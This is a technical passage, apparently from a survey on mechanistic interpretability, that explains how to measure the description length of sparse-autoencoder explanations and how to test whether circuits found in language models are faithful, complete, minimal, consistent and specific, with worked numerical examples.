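A description of one prompt can easily list the inactive features with the smallest margins alongside the active ones, since the encoder has already computed all the scores. Running the model again is usually the best way to find out what an ablation does to later features. On an A100 GPU, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

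## Counting the cost of a description in bits

The cut-offs for lists and the pruning thresholds for graphs measure length by counting features, which leaves out how many features there were to choose from. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so naming one feature takes about 10 bits if the dictionary has 1,000 features and about 20 if it has a million. Naming ten features therefore takes about 100 more bits with the larger dictionary, although the count is the same.

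In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation's parsimony, the number of things it mentions, from its conciseness, the number of bits needed to transmit it. They warn that parsimony counts simple and complex objects equally, and that it is often unclear what counts as one object. For example, Marks and colleagues count an error term, which is a whole unlabelled vector, as one node. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. No algorithm can compute this for every case, so conciseness is the more practical measure.

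### The bound for one activation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to another person. The sender runs the encoder and transmits the active features, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. For each active feature, the sender has to transmit two things:

- which of the D features in the dictionary it is, which takes log₂ D bits
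- its coefficient, which takes B bits at the chosen precision

The receiver sets every feature that the sender doesn't mention to zero, so inactive features cost nothing. With L0 active features, this gives

description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

This is an upper bound because a sender who knows how often each feature is active can give the common ones shorter names.

Ranking dictionaries by this bound can give the opposite order from ranking them by L0. With 7 bits per coefficient, 60 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 take 60 × (7 + 14) = 1,260 bits, while 50 active features from a dictionary of about a million take 50 × (7 + 20) = 1,350 bits. Doubling the size of a dictionary adds one bit per active feature. If each active feature takes 21.6 bits before the doubling, L0 has to fall by more than 1/22.6, or about 4.4%, to shorten the code.

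A description of a whole prompt must also name the layer and token where each feature is active. In a 26-layer model with 16,384 features per layer, a 20-token prompt has 8.5 million possible nodes, so each name takes 23 bits. A list of 50 nodes with their coefficients then takes about 1,500 bits.

### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. They allow 7 bits per coefficient, because coefficients are never negative and an 8-bit number can drop its sign bit. They compare this code with two extremes. In the dense code, the sender transmits all 768 numbers of the activation. In the one-hot code, the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible 128-token input, so one entry is always enough, but its index takes many bits.

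| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Dense | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One-hot | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the one-hot code. That figure is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds these two parts, which gives 2,006 bits. (Even the 7 bits for a coefficient are unnecessary, because each entry in this dictionary is already a complete activation.) With this correction, the one-hot code is shorter than the dense code instead of more than twice as long. The SAE code is still the shortest of the three.

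The SAE code can be shorter still. The bound pays for naming the 65 features in a particular order, which the receiver doesn't need. The number of unordered sets of 65 features is

25,000! / (65! × 24,935!) ≈ 2^647.5

so 648 bits are enough to name the set, compared with 950 for the ordered list. The sender can then transmit the coefficients in dictionary order, which takes 455 bits, for a total of about 1,103.

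A more serious problem with the comparison is that the dense code is more accurate than the SAE. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the dense code loses only what 7-bit rounding removes. This difference has a large effect, although Ayonrinde and colleagues call it slightly unfair. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code that may lose 7% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number. For 768 numbers that is 1,473 bits, compared with 5,376 for the dense code. Most of the SAE's advantage over the dense code therefore comes from the error it is allowed to make. Its 1,103 bits are about a quarter fewer than the 1,473 for an ideal code with the same error.

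Comparing lengths therefore requires fixing the accuracy first. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the minimum description length principle to choose the SAE with the shortest code among all those whose error is below a set tolerance. The tolerance can apply to the rebuilt activation or to the model's loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Some splits add a useful distinction, while others make the dictionary larger without explaining more. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention earlier work in which an SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Such splits can score better on a count of active features even when they add bits to the description.

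Suppose A and B are binary concepts, each present on 10% of inputs. One SAE has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both are active when both concepts are present. Another SAE has three features, for A alone, for B alone, and for both together, so at most one is active at a time. The two SAEs rebuild exactly the same activations.

If a feature is active with probability p, the average number of bits needed to say whether it is active is its entropy:

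H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With one feature for A and one for B, the total is 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, however often A and B occur together. If A and B are independent, both are present on 1% of inputs and each is present alone on 9%, so three features (A alone, B alone, and both together) take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.873 + 0.081 = 0.954 bits. If both are present on 9% of inputs, each is alone on only 1%, and the three-feature total falls to 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits.

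| A and B both present | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, because it replaces two active features with one whenever A and B occur together. It saves bits only in the second case, because the code handles each feature separately. This means the code can't use the fact that A makes B more likely when there are two features, or that an active feature rules out the other two when there are three. At these frequencies, splitting starts to save bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

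When one concept includes another, the shorter code can have more active features. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" have an L0 of 0.20 and take 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. The sender can instead say whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This raises L0 to 0.30 but takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) = 0.922 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter. The saving here is small, and it requires an SAE with the hierarchy built in.

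### Choosing a dictionary by code length

To test their principle, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active features, and compared settings that gave the same reconstruction error. They rounded the coefficients to about 5 bits, which hardly changed the error, and calculated the code length from how often each feature took each value.

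The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Smaller dictionaries needed many active features, so most of the bits encoded coefficients, and the features looked like small fragments of digits. In the largest dictionaries, few features were active, but identifying each one took many bits. Those features resembled whole digits from the dataset, so the SAE had largely memorised examples instead of finding their parts.

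Minimising L0 would have favoured the memorised digits, so this is a success for counting bits. But the SAEs compressed images rather than a network's activations, and the researchers judged the features by looking at samples. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the shortest code for a language model would have the most readable features. The method also takes a lot of computation because it requires training a separate SAE for every setting. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training objective instead.

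### Understanding features one at a time

The shortest possible code might be impossible to read. If the decoder were nonlinear, the effect of one feature could depend on which others were active, and 25,000 features form 312 million pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations:

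explanation of all features together ≈ explanation of f₁ + explanation of f₂ + …

For explanations in words, adding means putting the words side by side, as with "big", "blue" and "ball". For activations, it means adding vectors, as any SAE with a linear decoder does. Independent additivity also justifies calculating a description's total bits by summing the bits for each feature.

A linear decoder guarantees that the features' contributions to the activation add up, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the features' effects on the output may not. Ma, Mei and Sala tested how close these effects are to additive in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026). For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the largest coefficients at one layer and token. They removed random subsets of these features, left the rest of the activation (including the error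 term) unchanged, and recorded the output, usually a logit difference.

They did this for 384 subsets per prompt. They fitted an additive model, with a constant and one number per feature, on 256 of the subsets and used it to predict the output for the other 128. Their additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that this model does not predict.

In the earlier example, where either of two features suffices, the output is 0 with neither feature and 1 otherwise. The best additive model predicts 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the four outputs is 0.1875, so the residual is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third.

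Real features came much closer to additivity than this pair. Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including verb agreement and recalling facts, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the later layers they focused on, the median residual was between 1.5% and 8.2%, so 17 numbers usually predicted most of the variation among the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features.

This could mean that the later layers are almost linear, in which case any 16 vectors would work as well. To check, the researchers rotated the features' contributions into 16 other vectors with the same sum and span. The original SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the residual was 2.2% with the SAE features and 12.0% with the rotated vectors. But for comparing numbers in the same model, the two were almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

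Additivity was usually worse in early layers. When Mistral 7B copied a name, the residual was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. Part of this improvement does not come from the SAE, since the rotated vectors mostly improved with depth too. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the residual on the same task was higher at layer 27 (25.6%) than at layer 8. Longer lists of features can also be less additive. In Gemma 3 1B, going from 6 to 20 features raised the residual for comparing numbers from 4.6% to 8.7%.

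Including a term for every pair of features raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996, averaged over the 18 combinations. But 16 features have 120 pairs, so the model grows from 17 numbers to 137, or from 136 bits to 1,096 at 8 bits per number. The additive description is therefore the better starting point in late layers, and a researcher can add the pairs that matter most on a given prompt.

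Features that researchers add to steer the model combine much less predictably. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, from different layers, and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pair terms raised its rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779 overall but lowered it in four of the 14 subject areas, probably because there was too little data to fit the pair terms well.

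The main tests also covered a simpler case than most descriptions of a prompt, because all 16 features were at the same layer and token. In an attribution graph, one feature may activate another in a later layer, so the effect of removing both can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The researchers also chose features by coefficient rather than by influence. The results support reading a list item by item when its features come from one late layer, but a graph that spans many layers needs its own test.

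### Blocks of features

Some concepts vary continuously, and a dictionary of single directions has to cut them into pieces. The vision model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves, each at a limited range of orientations. SAE features divide the circle of orientations similarly, with a separate feature for each range. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues represented all the orientations with a single block of features in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026).

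A block is a group of b directions that are active or inactive together. The size of the block's contribution shows how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates inside the block show which version of the concept is present, such as the orientation of a curve. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, one block followed the amount of sunlight on an object, whatever the object was.

Blocks save bits because one name covers several directions. If k of G blocks are active, naming them takes

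log₂ [ G! / (k! × (G − k)!) ] bits

Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same total number of directions has 24,576 features, and specifying which 48 are active takes 497 bits.

Fel and colleagues count this as one of four costs:

total bits = names of the active blocks + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

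The sender also transmits the error, down to a fixed tolerance, so all dictionaries give the same accuracy. This avoids the unfair comparison in the GPT-2 example. To choose the tolerance, the researchers gradually reduced the precision of DINOv3's activations and measured its performance on three tasks. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions barely fell until 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation was more sensitive, and keeping 95% of its accuracy required about 90% of the variance.

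The researchers then trained 288 dictionaries with different block sizes, widths and numbers of active blocks. Larger blocks leave less error to transmit but have more coordinates, so the best size balances the two. When the directions within each block had to be perpendicular, blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions gave the shortest codes at the 20% tolerance, and the best size fell as the dictionary grew.

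This result depends partly on the type of block. In a version without the perpendicularity requirement, the best size was 1 to 3 dimensions. A one-dimensional block is essentially an ordinary SAE feature, so in some settings larger blocks gave no saving. Fel and colleagues also say the differences near the optimum were small and the general trend is more reliable than any exact size. Still, the main result agrees with a separate measurement, in which blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

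All of this evidence comes from vision models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language if applied directly. A list of single features needs one label per feature, while a block needs a label and an explanation of its coordinates. The added explanation is worthwhile for curve orientation, where a single angle replaces a dozen features, but less so for a block whose coordinates have no obvious meaning.

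### Paying for the dictionary and the labels

A receiver needs the right dictionary to use these codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in the total length, but ignore its length for a large dataset because the sender transmits it only once.

For a single prompt, the dictionary would take up most of the bits. The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 features of 768 numbers each, which takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. Spread over a 20-token prompt, it would add 7.7 million bits per token. The SAE code saves 3,971 bits per token over the dense code, so it takes about 39,000 tokens to make up for the dictionary. The one-hot code is a more extreme case, because its 2,006 bits seem reasonable only if we leave out its dictionary of about 10⁶⁰² entries.

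Fel and colleagues instead divide the cost of the dictionary by the number of tokens N that it serves:

dictionary bits per token = ½ × G × b × (d − b) × log₂ N / N

A dictionary with perpendicular blocks has G × b × (d − b) free parameters, where G is the number of blocks, b is the number of dimensions in each block, and d is the number of dimensions in the activation. Each parameter takes ½ log₂ N bits, where N is the number of tokens, because more data justifies storing it more precisely. For 8,192 blocks of three dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, the dictionary takes 187 bits per token with a million tokens and 0.3 bits per token with a billion.

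Whether to count the bits needed to describe the dictionary depends on how people use it. If many researchers share a public suite, it is fair to assume that the receiver already has the dictionary and to count only the bits for the prompt. If someone trains a dictionary for one analysis, leaving it out omits most of the bits. Leaving it out also omits most of the bits when comparing dictionaries of very different sizes, because L0 × (B + log₂ D) grows by only one bit per active feature when the dictionary doubles in size.

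These totals also leave out the bits needed to explain what the features mean. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the coefficients and feature vectors as the explanation, although they note that, strictly, these should then be interpreted in words. Labels would add little to the size of the dictionary. If each label has ten tokens at 15.6 bits per token, labels for all 25,000 features take 3.9 million bits, compared with 154 million for the vectors.

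A human reader can't memorise 25,000 labels and has to read the relevant ones each time. For 65 active features, the reader needs 650 tokens of text, or about 10,150 bits, to explain a single token of the prompt. This is seven times the length of the SAE code, and it depends on the number of active features and the length of their labels, not on the size of the dictionary. L0 is therefore a better guide to reading time than the bound, though the bound is better for comparing dictionaries. Neither measures whether the labels are correct, because a wrong label takes as many bits as a correct one.

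### What the description should compress

Ayonrinde and colleagues use an SAE to compress activations. If compression were the only goal and the receiver also had GPT-2, sending the text itself would take far fewer bits. A text of 128 tokens takes 1,999 bits, or 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver can run the model on it to get all 128 activations exactly. The SAE code takes 1,405 bits per token and reproduces the activations only approximately.

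The text does not explain what the model did. A short code is a sign of a good explanation only if a person can interpret its parts. The example also shows how much the code's length depends on what the receiver already has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by defining description length relative to a background theory.

A description can also compress activations accurately without capturing what the model does with them. In the toy network with the French and plural features, a small error term contributed nearly half of the output. Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B. They used the additive model to choose the subset of features with the highest predicted output, then measured how far its actual output fell short of the best subset's. This shortfall was almost uncorrelated with the SAE's reconstruction error and modestly correlated, at about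 0.2, with the additivity residual. An SAE with a small reconstruction error can still have features whose joint effects are hard to predict.

Another option is to compress the model's behaviour on a dataset. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's accuracy as the probability it gives to the observed data. In bits, the total cost is then

length of the explanation + log₂(1 / probability of the data given the explanation)

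For example, suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" on 1,000 prompts and chooses each equally often. Without an explanation, recording its choices takes 1,000 bits. If an explanation gives each actual choice a probability of 0.9, recording them takes 1,000 × log₂(1/0.9) = 152 bits. The explanation saves bits overall if writing it down takes fewer than 848 bits.

Research on compact proofs also focuses on behaviour. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues, who used interpretability to prove guarantees about a model's performance and found that better understanding led to shorter proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this one of the more promising approaches because it accounts for many qualities of a good explanation. Other researchers compress the network itself, by counting the bits needed to specify which parts of its weights each input uses.

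Compressing behaviour works poorly for a single input, because there is so little behaviour to compress. The choice between "is" and "are" takes one bit, and no explanation of it could be shorter. A description of one prompt therefore has to account for more than the model's answer. The most useful target is how the answer would change if someone removed some of the features. The experiments of Ma and colleagues had 65,536 such cases for each prompt, and 17 numbers predicted most of the variation in late layers. Those numbers are a large compression of the cases and, unlike a short code for the activation, they describe how the features affect the output.

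## Testing whether the short description is faithful

A wrong description can be as short as a correct one, so researchers have to test each description against the model. The faithfulness and completeness scores depend on several settings, and trying enough combinations may produce a high score by chance, so it is important to choose the settings before looking at any results.

### A test procedure for one prompt

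Suppose a description lists 50 SAE features for one prompt. The test then has four steps:

1. Write down the output measure, the replacement value for ablated features, the treatment of error terms, and the target, such as a faithfulness of 0.8. Set aside cases for the final test. For a claim about one prompt, these can be combinations of ablations and edited versions of the prompt that played no part in finding the features. For a claim about a task, they are new prompts.
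2. Draw 100 random sets of 50 features from the other active features, with the same number from each layer as in the circuit, and score them in the same way.
3. Measure faithfulness by ablating everything except the circuit, and completeness by ablating only the circuit.
4. Use the description to predict the results of the interventions set aside in step 1, and then run them.

Steps 2 and 3 take 204 forward passes: one for the original run, one with everything ablated, and two for each of the 101 sets.

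The random sets are necessary because ablating almost anything does some damage. If they are nearly as faithful as the circuit, then almost any 50 features would have done, and the description hasn't identified anything special. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their measure of how much a circuit matters:

necessity = [accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated] / accuracy of the intact model

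Necessity compares a model's accuracy when the circuit is ablated with its accuracy when a random set of the same size and mix of component types is ablated. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 80% with the random set ablated and 35% with the circuit ablated, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. Li and Subramani found their circuits on 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 others.

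Step 4 is the hardest to pass by accident, because the researcher has to predict the result beforehand. For example, if a graph links a "Texas" feature to a "say Austin" feature, suppressing the first should weaken the second and lower the score of "Austin". It helps to predict the size of the change as well as its direction, and to include some interventions that should have no effect. The researcher should also fix the strength of each intervention in advance, instead of searching for a strength that produces the predicted result.

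### How the settings change the score

The value that replaces the units outside a circuit can matter as much as the circuit itself. Suppose a toy model continues "The secretaries near the cars", and its preference for "are" over "is" equals 2u + v + w. The unit u is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, w is the same for the noun nearest the verb, and v is always 1. Both nouns are plural here, so the output is 4. Half of the subjects and half of the nearest nouns in the dataset are plural, so u and w each average 0. The circuit contains only u, so replacing v and w with zero gives an output of 2, while replacing them with their dataset averages gives 3.

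| Replacement | Values of u, v and w when ablated | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Twin input, "The secretary near the cars" | −1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. With zeros, the circuit has to account for everything that contributes to the output. With averages, it only has to account for what varies between prompts, and with a twin input, only for the effect of changing the subject. A score of 1.00 with a twin input therefore doesn't show that the circuit explains the whole preference. (Some work on parameter components uses a stricter test, adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging replacement values.)

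In a LessWrong post from a 2023–24 research training programme, Niels and Iván describe the same problem for any part of a network whose value is constant and nonzero on the task. Setting that part to zero is likely to give the circuit a very bad score, while replacing its value with the one from another input gives a very good score.

The conclusions may be more stable than the exact numbers. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average values instead of zeros. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86, and some scores changed considerably. For example, in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, the necessity of the neuron circuits they found with RelP fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

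Which errors the test can detect also depends on the output measure. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the intact model gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 2 and "the" 1, while the circuit alone gives them 3, 0 and 4. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in both cases, so the circuit matches the model exactly on this measure. But the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 94% to 27%, and the circuit's most likely next word is "the".

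KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions, catches this error. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 1.7 bits here. But it also counts changes to words unrelated to the question, so Chen and colleagues report task accuracy as well. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse, because it stays the same until the top answer changes. For a single prompt, the logit difference is a good main measure if the description claims to explain a choice between two words. Checking that the circuit's top token matches the model's is still worthwhile.

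Errors on individual prompts can also cancel out in an average. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit gives 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other, its average is also 4 and its faithfulness is 1, but its mean absolute error is 2, half of the full effect. A faithfulness score for a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence about any single prompt unless the researcher also reports how much the individual scores vary.

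Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out features that oppose the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit includes every feature that supports the answer but omits others that lower the difference by 1.0, it gives 5.0 by itself. Its faithfulness is (5.0 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 1.29. This is no better than 0.71, because both are 0.29 away from the intact model's score of 1. Adding the opposing features would lower the score to 1, so a larger circuit can have a lower score and still be a better description.

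Finally, the score depends on what happens to the error terms. In the toy network with the French and plural features, the plural feature contributed 0.5 of the total output of 1.2, and the error term 0.55. A circuit that contains only the plural feature can have three different scores:

| Treatment of the error term | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated with everything else | 0.5 / 1.2 | 0.42 |
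| Kept in every run, including the baseline | (1.05 − 0.55) / (1.2 − 0.55) | 0.77 |
| Counted as part of the circuit | 1.05 / 1.2 | 0.88 |

When Li and Subramani tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, they kept every error term at its value on the original prompt. On their prompts, the error accounted for 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. An error term from the original prompt can carry information about the right answer, so ablating features may seem less damaging than it otherwise would. The safest approach is to report the score both with and without the error terms.

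### When the target decides the result

Even with all these settings fixed, a comparison of two circuits can depend on the faithfulness target. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens. One copy received standard training and the other adversarial training, in which an attack slightly shifts the inputs to make the model's predictions worse. Both copies still chose the right name in over 99% of the sentences about Mary and John.

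Elimadi then scored the 32,491 connections, or edges, between each model's attention heads and MLPs. The test kept the highest-scoring edges and replaced the rest with their values from sentences with the names swapped. The table shows faithfulness on 200 prompts.

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
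| Adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model needs 512 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 and the adversarially trained model needs 2,000. A researcher could therefore report that either model has the smaller circuit, or that the circuits are the same size, depending on the target they chose.

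The two models tie at 85% partly because of the sizes tested. Both reach it somewhere between 512 and 1,000 edges, and the experiment did not test any sizes in between. The eightfold gap at 95% depends on counting the first size that reaches the target. The adversarially trained model drops back to 92% at 4,000 edges and stays above 95% only from 8,000 edges onwards, so the gap is twofold if we count the size from which each model stays above the target.

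The smallest circuits had negative scores. With a single edge, both models scored about −0.97, meaning they favoured the wrong name even more than with every edge replaced. Elimadi suggests this happens because the ranking uses the absolute values of edge scores and so includes edges that oppose the answer.

The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the three other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and with a second training dataset. But all the models were versions of GPT-2 Small, and this was the only task on which they performed equally well. The adversarially trained model had 26% fewer active SAE features at the relevant positions, so a lower feature count did not reliably predict a smaller circuit. For a single prompt, it is best to report the circuit's size at several targets and say which was chosen in advance.

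### Redundancy and the three gates

A circuit can reach its faithfulness target and still omit backup components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Chen and colleagues distinguish AND gates (which need all their inputs), OR gates (which need only one) and ADDER gates (which sum them). These gates respond differently to ablation and restoration, which helps to find such omissions. The table shows how the output changes for gates with two inputs and a total effect of 1.

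| Gate | Ablate one input | Ablate both | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

A search that removes inputs one after another finds only one input of an OR gate, because the last remaining input becomes necessary. The order of removal determines which one it finds.

Chen and colleagues give a small example in which A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. If each gate contributes 1, the full output is 2.

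| Inputs in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output with the circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because A₄ can still activate the OR gate after the circuit is ablated. The second circuit is complete, because ablating it stops both gates, but it is not faithful, because it cannot activate the AND gate by itself. So the smallest faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate and only one input of an OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs only one input of an AND gate and every input of an OR gate. Both need every input of an ADDER gate.

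To check their classification on real components, Chen and colleagues removed one or two randomly chosen connections into the same component of GPT-2 Small, repeating this 30 times per component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. This is a useful test of a description that makes claims about redundancy, because each type of gate should produce a different pattern.

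They also built circuits by searching in both directions at once. Removing these circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by ablation alone, but the two kinds were about equally faithful. Measuring faithfulness therefore couldn't reveal that the circuits found by ablation alone had left out backups. Real components are rarely pure gates, so the labels are best treated as a summary of how the components respond to ablation.

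### Circuits that contain smaller circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit in their study of the sentences about Mary and John. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model. It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform about equally after removing any group of the circuit's units from both, which is a stricter definition than the completeness ratio. It is minimal if every unit makes a large difference, at least after removing some other units.

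A circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain useless parts. In an example from Niels and Iván, unit A does the whole task, a second unit always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The model adds the three outputs, so the two constants cancel.

| Circuit | Performance |
|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | 1 |
| A and −1 | 0 |
| A and +1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |

The full set of three units is the whole model, so it matches the model's performance and is complete. It is also minimal, since removing any one unit reduces performance to 0. But A alone also meets all three criteria. The minimality test removes one additional unit at a time and never compares the full circuit with the circuit with both constants removed.

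The result also depends on how the researcher divides the model into units. If one unit contains both constants, removing it changes nothing, so the same circuit is no longer minimal. A circuit that is minimal when the units are neurons may therefore not be minimal when they are larger components, and vice versa.

Niels and Iván conclude that a test for minimality should cover every subset of the circuit. Testing every subset isn't possible for a list of 50 features, which has about 10¹⁵ subsets, but a researcher can remove random groups of features, and pairs of features with opposite effects. If removing either kind doesn't change the output, the description is longer than it needs to be.

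Different searches can also produce different circuits for the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with each of several methods, using different random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on the sentences about Mary and John, pairs of circuits from ablation alone differed by more edges than pairs from both directions. The gap averaged about 90 edges with a method that learns which edges to keep, and 22 with a step-by-step search. This fits the idea that part of the variation comes from choosing among interchangeable inputs.

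The choice of scoring method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared circuits from RelP with circuits from attribution patching with integrated gradients, measuring overlap as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23 for attention heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. With integrated gradients, the circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

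Rai and colleagues cite work that found several circuits with little overlap that could each support the same task. A faithful circuit is therefore evidence that its features are sufficient under the chosen ablation, but not that they are the only possible description. Features that appear under several seeds and scoring methods are a safer basis for an explanation.

### Consistency and specificity

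If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, most of the same units should appear across examples of that task, and the circuit should differ from those for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the sentences about Mary and John, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

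Each prompt's circuit is the highest-scoring 10% of units for that prompt. The task's circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating other tasks' circuits. In the table, "components" are attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

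| Units and scoring method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (average) | Specificity gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific to their task. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's circuit did far more damage than ablating random components, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much. Comparing a circuit with random ones can therefore show that it matters to the model, but not that it matters to this task in particular. Ablating an unrelated task's circuit is a better check for that.

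One reason for the low specificity is that different tasks share many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Li and Subramani also took pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition itself, compared with 25% on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

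The neuron circuits, by contrast, were much more specific to their task, but few neurons appeared in most of the circuits for individual examples. Dividing the model more finely seems to separate tasks better, but it also reduces the overlap between circuits for examples of the same task.

Li and Subramani tested whether SAE features solve this problem, since each feature should stand for one concept. They used Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE of about 16,000 features after each of its 26 layers. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's feature circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Most of that difference came from the addition task. For components, the share was at least 91% on every task. The average specificity gap, as a share of the original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components.

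The features' one clear advantage was that their circuits were smaller, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242 for the neuron circuits, with similar necessity and specificity. Using SAEs with about 65,000 features did not make the circuits more consistent. These results come from one model, and the neuron circuits include only MLP neurons, while the SAEs cover the whole residual stream.

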